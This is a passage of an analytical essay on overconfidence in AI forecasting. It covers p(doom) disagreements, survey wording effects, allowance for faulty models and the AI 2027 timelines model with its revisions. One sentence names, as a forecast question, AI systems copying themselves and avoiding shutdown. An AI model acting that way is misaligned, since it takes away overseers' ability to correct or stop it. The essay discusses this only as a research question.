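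The margin was small, however, and the comparison is open to dispute. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the scores on platform questions, found that no entrant reliably beat its baseline after a correction for 527 comparisons, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions and leaves out what superforecasters gain from working in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its point about yes-or-no questions is important here because a benchmark without numerical ranges can't test whether AI forecasters make their ranges too narrow.

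It is also unclear how much better any forecaster can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out two possibilities. Either the best people are already near the limit of how predictable the world is, and AI systems will level off at or slightly above them, or the systems will keep improving until they are far ahead. Even if they do pull far ahead, this would first show up on questions that resolve within months. No forecaster has a scored record on questions about AI that take decades to resolve, so matching the superforecasters would not show that a system's p(doom) is reliable.

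## Signs of overconfidence before the outcome is known

Some overconfidence can be detected before the outcome is known. If two people are each 90% sure of incompatible answers, at least one of them must be wrong, even if it isn't yet clear which. The same reasoning applies to larger groups and to one person whose answers to related questions are inconsistent.

### Ranges that can't all be right

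In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of the leading AI companies. He asked for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) examined the replies the following February, long before he could grade them.

For one question, readers predicted what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best available AI system would beat. Each gave a range and claimed to be 90% sure that it contained the answer. They could have given a range as wide as 0 to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half can contain the result, whatever it is.

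If all the readers were calibrated, 90% of their ranges would contain the result on average, even if their errors had shared causes. Calibrated people could still give widely conflicting ranges on an occasional question if they did better than 90% on the others. But Carlini found overconfidence on all of his questions, which leaves little room for better results elsewhere to compensate. He saw it both in people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and in people who think it is a fad.

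His readers chose to take part. He didn't pay them for accuracy, so some may have preferred a narrow range that expressed an opinion to a wide, uninformative one. Some may also have had different contests in mind, in which case their ranges could differ without being too narrow. The AI Digest respondents who gave ranges chose more sensible widths, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and most respondents gave no range, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

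Passing the test also doesn't rule out overconfidence. If every reader had written "80 to 85", their ranges would have agreed, but the true number could still have been outside them.

### Informed people who disagree

Conflicting probabilities are harder to interpret than conflicting ranges, because no single outcome can prove either a 20% forecast or a 0.12% forecast wrong. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports these as the final median forecasts of two groups in a Forecasting Research Institute study. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics, whose median was 0.12%, were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants,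 whose median was 20%, were domain experts whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

The size of the disagreement is clearest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, so the groups' odds differ by a factor of about 208.

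An observation that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't should double a person's odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before. So if two groups start from the same odds and have the same evidence, their odds can end up differing by a factor of 208 only if they weigh that evidence differently. It is as if one group thought that nearly eight separate pieces of evidence each doubled the odds, and the other thought that all of them were irrelevant. At least one group would have to be badly wrong about how strong the evidence is.

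By the end, the participants had much of the same evidence. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with a median of 80 hours' work for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. AI experts in general have less evidence in common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found that 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas, while the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, but the survey suggests that some public disagreement about p(doom) arises because people don't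 know the same arguments.

Discussion barely narrowed the gap among the 22 participants. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the two moves were similar in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, which reduced the ratio between the two groups' odds from about 333 to 208.

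Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but the arguments may not have persuaded all of them. Three said they lowered theirs because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament either, although it offered money for persuading others.

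The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, they could expect the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

One could defend both groups by saying that reasonable people may start from different assumptions. If their starting odds differ by a factor of 208 and they agree on the weight of every piece of evidence, their final odds will differ by the same factor, without either group having misjudged the evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that the groups did start from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the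 arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups' different starting points explain why they disagree, but are weaker grounds for their confidence. Both starting points are claims about which part of history AI resembles, and neither group can be sure it has picked the right part. If a sceptic accepts a 5% chance that the other group's comparison is right and the risk is therefore 20%, her own forecast should be about 1.1%, nine times the sceptics' median. A concerned participant who makes the same concession to the sceptics moves only from 20% to 19%.

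Such doubts matter most to people who are nearly certain, whether of doom or of avoiding it. Yampolskiy's 99.99% probability of doom leaves a 0.01% chance of avoiding it. If he granted a one-in-twenty chance that the right probability of doom was 20%, his chance of avoiding it would rise to about 4%.

Much of the disagreement is also about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Their odds differed by a factor of only 1.6. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being. Both groups were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

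The sceptics' thousand-year forecast provides a rough check on their 0.12%. If they spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, some nineteen times as much. The two figures are consistent only if a sceptic attributes the gap to the milder harms that the thousand-year question counts, expects most of the danger to come later, or both.

The institute picked these participants because they disagreed, so the factor of 208 doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. We also can't tell from it which group is wrong, and both are wrong if the right figure is 3%.

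### What a tight forecast can hide

Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. Half of the economists gave forecasts between 2% and 3% for the late 2020s.

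The economists also made forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance on average, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2020s rose to 3.3%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. Their forecasts for 2050 varied more. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges for the share of adults who would be working or looking for work, which is now about 62%. With rapid progress, the combined 80% range was about 45% to 65%.

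The overall forecasts look so similar partly because an unlikely scenario barely changes a median. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and is sure that growth would then be far above normal. The half of her probability that lies below her overall median must all come from the 86% she gives to slower progress. Her overall median is therefore the 58th percentile of her forecast for slower progress, instead of the 50th, whether she thinks rapid AI progress would bring growth of 8% or 30%. Two economists can therefore both forecast 2.5% growth and still disagree enormously about what advanced AI would do.

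Karger and colleagues measured where the spread in the forecasts came from. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. For growth in the period to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given a level of AI progress | 78.7% |
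| Disagreement between economists about growth, given a level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI mattered more than fifty times as much as disagreement about its progress. Other outcomes followed the same pattern. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI.

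Despite the 0.3%, economists disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because the typical economist thinks even very capable AI would add less than a percentage point to growth. If rapid progress adds 0.8 points, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds about a tenth of a point to expected growth. For someone who thinks rapid progress would lift growth to 10%, the same change adds a full point.

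The division also depends on everyone understanding "rapid" the same way. Each scenario combines research, programming and robotics, so two economists may picture different machines, and part of their disagreement about AI would then count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because people's written reasons showed a broadly consistent understanding of the scenarios. They also suggest that forecasters may have stuck too closely to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

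Asking for both kinds of forecast also exposes answers that contradict each other. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and thinks that growth would then have a 50% chance of exceeding 5%. Together, these answers imply at least a 10% chance of growth above 5% overall. If she puts that overall chance at only 2%, either her overall range is too narrow by her own standards or she has overstated the chance of rapid progress.

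Karger and colleagues found contradictions of this general kind in 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, and excluded them from the calculation above. Superforecasters tended to contradict themselves less often than the economists, and the public more often. Some contradictions may come from the curves the researchers fitted rather than from the forecasters.

### The same question in different words

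If researchers randomly assign people to two large groups and change only the wording of a question, differences in knowledge or starting assumptions can't explain a gap between the groups' answers. AI Impacts, a research group, has built such comparisons into its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

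In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to reach fixed probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely the event was within fixed numbers of years. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. But when respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among those who estimated years and after 34 years among those who estimated probabilities.

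A second change of wording had a larger effect. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of the respondents about "every task" and 774 about "all occupations". The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. In 2022 the gap had been 104 years, from 2060 to 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a large gap in the first edition of the survey, which had 352 respondents. These gaps are odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should already be able to do every job, or be close to it.

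Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt AI, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. Respondents may therefore have understood the two questions to be about somewhat different things, but a reader who sees only one of the dates can't know that.

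The published dates come from curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers and then averaged. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any fitting:

| Question in 2023 | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
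| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

When AI Impacts asked AI researchers how long it would take to reach a 90% chance of automating every task, they answered 50 years. But people from the same pool gave only a 10% chance when asked how likely it was that all occupations would be automated within 50 years. The odds are 9 to 1 in the first answer and 1 to 9 in the second, a factor of 81. That is a substantial fraction of the factor of 208 in the study of 22 people, even though the institute recruited those people from opposite camps and AI Impacts only reworded a question.

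The wording effects also show that respondents' ranges are probably too narrow. The median answers of people who named years give an 80% range of 5 to 50 years for every task, which leaves a 10% chance that the wait will be longer than 50 years. But the median respondent who named probabilities saw a 50% chance that it would be longer than 40 years. If wording can change the answers this much, respondents' beliefs are less definite than either set of answers suggests. Grace and colleagues treat the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and they don't know which wording produces better ones.

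Wording can affect estimates of very small probabilities even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2022 tournament in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risks from AI that were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds. AI researchers are probably less affected by wording, since more of them have thought about the subject and are used to numbers. In the 2023 survey, three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But researchers answered in percentages in every version, so the similar medians don't show how they would have answered after seeing examples in odds.

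Adamczewski also found strong disagreement among experts, like the disagreement Carlini saw among his readers. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations, the median forecast reached 50% in 2073, but for 2048 a quarter of the experts gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. On occupations alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The experts in one of those clusters will turn out to have been almost certain of the wrong answer. The split may be somewhat exaggerated, because Adamczewski inferred these probabilities from curves drawn through three answers per person, and such curves can fit badly near 0% and 100%.

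These dates are also getting old. Judging by the list of posts on the AI Impacts blog, the 2023 edition was still the latest with published results in January 2026. The group ran another survey in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon". She was replying to a question from AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

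### A share of votes is not a probability

Sometimes respondents and the people who report their answers understand a question differently. In its first report on LEAP, in autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. But the institute had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

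A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, as anyone who follows elections knows. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win. In LEAP's case, suppose an expert thinks that the probability of rapid progress is p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it even if progress isn't. The share she should expect on average is

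p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If she thinks a is 80% and b is 15%, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a probability of about 12%. If she expects a cautious panel, with a at 50% and b at 5%, the same answer means she gives it a probability of 40%. She will also answer 23% if she is sure progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of her colleagues to say it was.

Predicted shares can hide overconfidence by making experts who are nearly certain look moderate. If a is 80% and b is 15%, an expert who is 99% sure that progress won't be rapid should predict a share of about 16%, and one who is 99% sure that it will be should predict about 79%.

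The institute had a good reason for asking the question this way, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the panel's votes will be easy to count and score. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report, which now presents the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. The correction doesn't fully fix the figure, because some respondents may have made the same mistake. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said he did. The institute could avoid the problem by asking for each expert's own probability as well as the predicted vote.

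### Finding the overconfident individuals

Conflicting ranges, or opposing camps that are each nearly certain, show that a group is overconfident but not which of its members are. Carlini's test can show that a few people aren't overconfident, such as any reader who wrote "0 to 100", but it can't show that a particular person is. The result of a single question won't show that either.

The wording experiments can't identify anyone either, because each respondent saw only one version of a question. A researcher could ask the same person both versions a few weeks apart and check whether the answers match.

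Of the methods used so far, only the search for contradictions in the economists' answers can flag a particular person as overconfident. But anyone whose answers to related questions are consistent will pass, even if they put the chance of doom at 99.99% or 0.01%.

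## Forecasts that rest on one quantitative model

Forecasts that all come from one quantitative model will rarely contradict each other, because the same equations produce them, but they all assume that the model is right. If a simulation of AI progress gives a 70% chance of some milestone by 2030, that figure reflects only the uncertainty that the builders put into the simulation, and leaves out the chance that they built it wrongly.

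### Allowing for a faulty model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include that chance. They were writing about disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. For any event X, their formula amounts to

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | not sound) × P(not sound),

where the upright bar means "given that" and a sound model is one that is accurate enough for the purpose and free of mistakes in the calculation.

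Suppose a model's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is 1%. A forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and she would put the risk at 20% if she learned that it wasn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%. That is almost five times the model's figure, and five-sixths of the 4.8% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

The 20%, which is what she would believe without the model, is the hardest number to estimate. If she had put it at 3%, her answer would have been 1.4%. So even a forecaster with a detailed model depends heavily on her own judgement when the question is poorly constrained.

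The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted.

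The same reasoning lowers probabilities near 100%, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but it hardly changes those in the middle. If a model gives 40%, and a forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise say 50%, she should say 42%.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its background theory, in the particular model built on that theory, or in its calculations. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 98% chance of being correct, the argument has a 79% chance of being sound. The allowance for calculation errors is reasonable, because audits of spreadsheets in everyday use, which Ord and colleagues cite, found errors in about 88% of them.

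### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read forecasts about AI. Its website had almost a million visitors within weeks of its publication in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how an AI company automates its own research and builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

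The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year. Its members' medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates, so they did not think the scenario would probably happen by 2027. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a newer median and so exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved.

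The dates drew on a model that Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do all the coding that AI research involves, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for every human research engineer. The simpler of the model's two versions extends the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success. These were its main inputs:

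| Input | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | None |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
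| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose how the trend would continue. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They had two main reasons for taking faster growth seriously. One was that the horizon had recently been doubling every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months over the whole period since 2019. The other was that, for people at least, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

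Whichever curve it used, the model also assumed that AI systems would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" curve rose faster than exponentially in calendar time.

A computer then ran the simulation many times. In each run it drew a random value for every uncertain input, picked one of the curves according to the stated chances, and calculated when the superhuman coder would arrive. The median forecast is the date by which half the runs reached that milestone. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

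The model's more complex version estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for skills the test doesn't measure, such as working with huge codebases or without feedback. It gave medians of 2028 and 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic then adjusted for influences outside the model, which moved their medians to 2030 and 2028. Lifland's 80% range now ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that worked on the model with them, reached a median of 2033. So the people closest to the model made a large allowance for it being wrong, which readers who remembered only "2027" left out.

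### What the choice of curve does

An example with round numbers shows how much a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks, the next doubling of task length will take 6 months, and the target is tasks of 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Reaching the target takes about 14.3 doublings, or 86 months if every doubling takes 6 months.

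If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on. The time for n doublings is then

60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which comes to 47 months for 14.3 doublings. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 60 months however many doublings there are. At 60 months the horizon becomes infinite, meaning that AI could complete tasks of any length with the same reliability. Other rates of change give very different dates:

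| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to reach 20,000 hours | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 174 | Never |
| The same | 86 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 62 | 120 |
| 10% shorter | 47 | 60 |
| 15% shorter | 36 | 40 |

The starting point has little effect on the forecast if each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI systems could complete only one-second tasks today, then with a constant doubling time they would reach the target 71 months later than if they started from one hour. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the delay would be less than 10 months, and the horizon would still become infinite at 60 months.

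For the same reason, the shortening curve turns great uncertainty about the horizon a superhuman coder needs into modest uncertainty about when one will arrive, but only if the curve is right. Lifland's range for that horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. Using his central values and leaving out the speed-up from AI's help with research, doublings of constant length take about five years to cross that range, while doublings that are each 10% shorter than the last cross it in 13 months.

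Early data can't show which curve is right. In the round-number example, the horizon after one year is 4 hours with constant doublings and 4.3 hours with doublings that shorten by 10%, a difference far too small to detect in a few noisy measurements. The two curves give 16 and 29 hours after two years, 64 and 415 after three, and 256 and about 40,000 after four. By the time the data clearly distinguish the curves, most of the forecast period is over.

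### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique after working through the model's code. He objected that two important inputs had no uncertainty. The simulation always started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, and whenever it used the superexponential curve, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, even without any speed-up from AI's help with research. Another reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

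The physicist also showed that the data were compatible with very different futures. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's only eleven data points and could hardly see a difference in how well they fitted. One led to an infinite horizon by 2030, the other to a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never.

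Some of his criticisms were about presentation. The published account of the complex version included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' guesses about when AI would master the test. The team had also widely shared a graph, presented as a picture of the forecast, that didn't come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, promised corrections and paid the critic $500. They did not accept that he had undermined their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland said that someone who agreed with the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, even if she was very confident that doublings wouldn't shorten on their own.

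They also defended building the model, which they called the least bad available, and invited others to do better. A forecast of this kind has to include influences that nobody has measured, and Lifland thought a best guess about each was better than leaving it out. Publishing the guesses had let a stranger find mistakes in them in his spare time, which he could not have done if they had published only the year 2027. Another commentator added that people have to plan on some assumption about AI, and that doing nothing is also a bet, usually that the future will be much like the present.

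These are good reasons to publish a model, but they don't make its output precise. One reader of the exchange objected that the least bad forecast isn't necessarily a good one. The critique's strongest points were the missing uncertainty and the rival curves, because they show directly that the simulated ranges were too narrow.

The critic's own curves are also evidence against people who were sure that nothing of the kind could happen soon. Most of the curves reached the milestone within ten years, because most were based, like the model, on the assumption that the trend would continue. The critic was also confident that AI couldn't cause a runaway acceleration through better software alone, but he didn't support that claim with analysis comparable to his analysis of the curves. The claim needs as much support as a claim that such an acceleration is coming.

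### Five years later, then earlier again

In his May 2025 revision, Lifland gave the rate of shortening its own range, among other changes. His median from the simpler model moved from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of his 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model altogether. With every input at its median, the old simple version had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings shortened, or September 2028 if they didn't. The new one, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, put it in December 2031. Lifland and his colleagues traced the five-year difference from January 2027 to these changes:

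| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI's help with research before the milestone | About 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate need | About 1 year |

Slower measured progress in the 80% time horizon accounted for only 0.6 of the five years. Most of the rest came from building the model differently. For example, the old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that improvements to AI software don't get harder to find as research goes on. The old model also had a bug. In one illustrative case, research halfway to the milestone should have been running 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code would have made it 3.06 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug moved the model's median by about nine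 months. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model and the calculations had both failed, and a simulation's results can't include the chance of either failure.

The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the old simple model's median date, compared with 50% under the old model. The estimate fell mainly because the builders rethought how to model the problem.

Their personal forecasts moved less than the model's, since they had never relied on it completely. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work moved from 2031 to 2035, and Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In April 2025 Lifland had set his median for the superhuman coder later than the model's because he suspected the model had errors he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had set it later.

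Kokotajlo's forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. He calculated that if he replaced the new model's superexponential growth with a constant doubling time and changed nothing else, his date for automated coding would move five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date would be 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder. The forecasts changed partly because of new time-horizon results. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would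 need from three years to one. He did this because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he did not derive the new figure from a measurement.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one extending the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers and the other the trend in the leading AI company's revenue. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a new contributor, still thought the combined model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. A weighted average gives the same figures for someone who thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chances at 20% and 40%.

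The latest revision was the most abrupt. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

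Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He pointed out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. METR's own estimate allows for large differences, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

In December 2025, the group's model forecast superhuman coding for late 2031, and eleven months later its members expected a more capable system in 2027. If the later forecast is right, the original model with its bug will have been more accurate than the corrected one. Fixing a mistake improves a model but doesn't necessarily make its next forecast more accurate, because the mistake may have been cancelling out another error.

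None of this shows that the group was overconfident. A calibrated forecaster changes her mind when she learns something, and these forecasts moved both earlier and later. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published 80% ranges, adjusted for influences outside the model, that contained every later median for the superhuman coder. The changes are a much bigger problem for anyone who planned as if the median from one version were accurate to within a year.

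### How the scenario's predictions turned out

The scenario made many predictions precise enough to check, and its authors have graded them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The biggest shortfall among the tests was on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well AI fixes problems in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.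 They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the actual lead at two months at most.

The authors got the 65% figure by averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the team had originally shared, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks almost exactly right when judged by the model but much too fast when judged by the graph.

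Later grades have been higher. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from leaving the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025 out of the August grading. That grading also recorded some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign of this.

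In August, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was far behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting value. In November, they calculated from METR's new estimate that it was five months ahead. Such a large change in three months suggests that nobody had been measuring this quantity well, although the model's dates depend heavily on it.

The authors graded themselves, but they published their figures and included predictions that went badly. Even a perfect grade would be little evidence of calibration, because a scenario is a single path with no probabilities attached. The grades show that this path was somewhat too fast for 2025, but far closer to what happened than a path on which AI hardly improved. They are also little evidence about the scenario's 2027 events, since curves that agree closely in the first year can differ by years on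 when those events happen.

### One big idea or several

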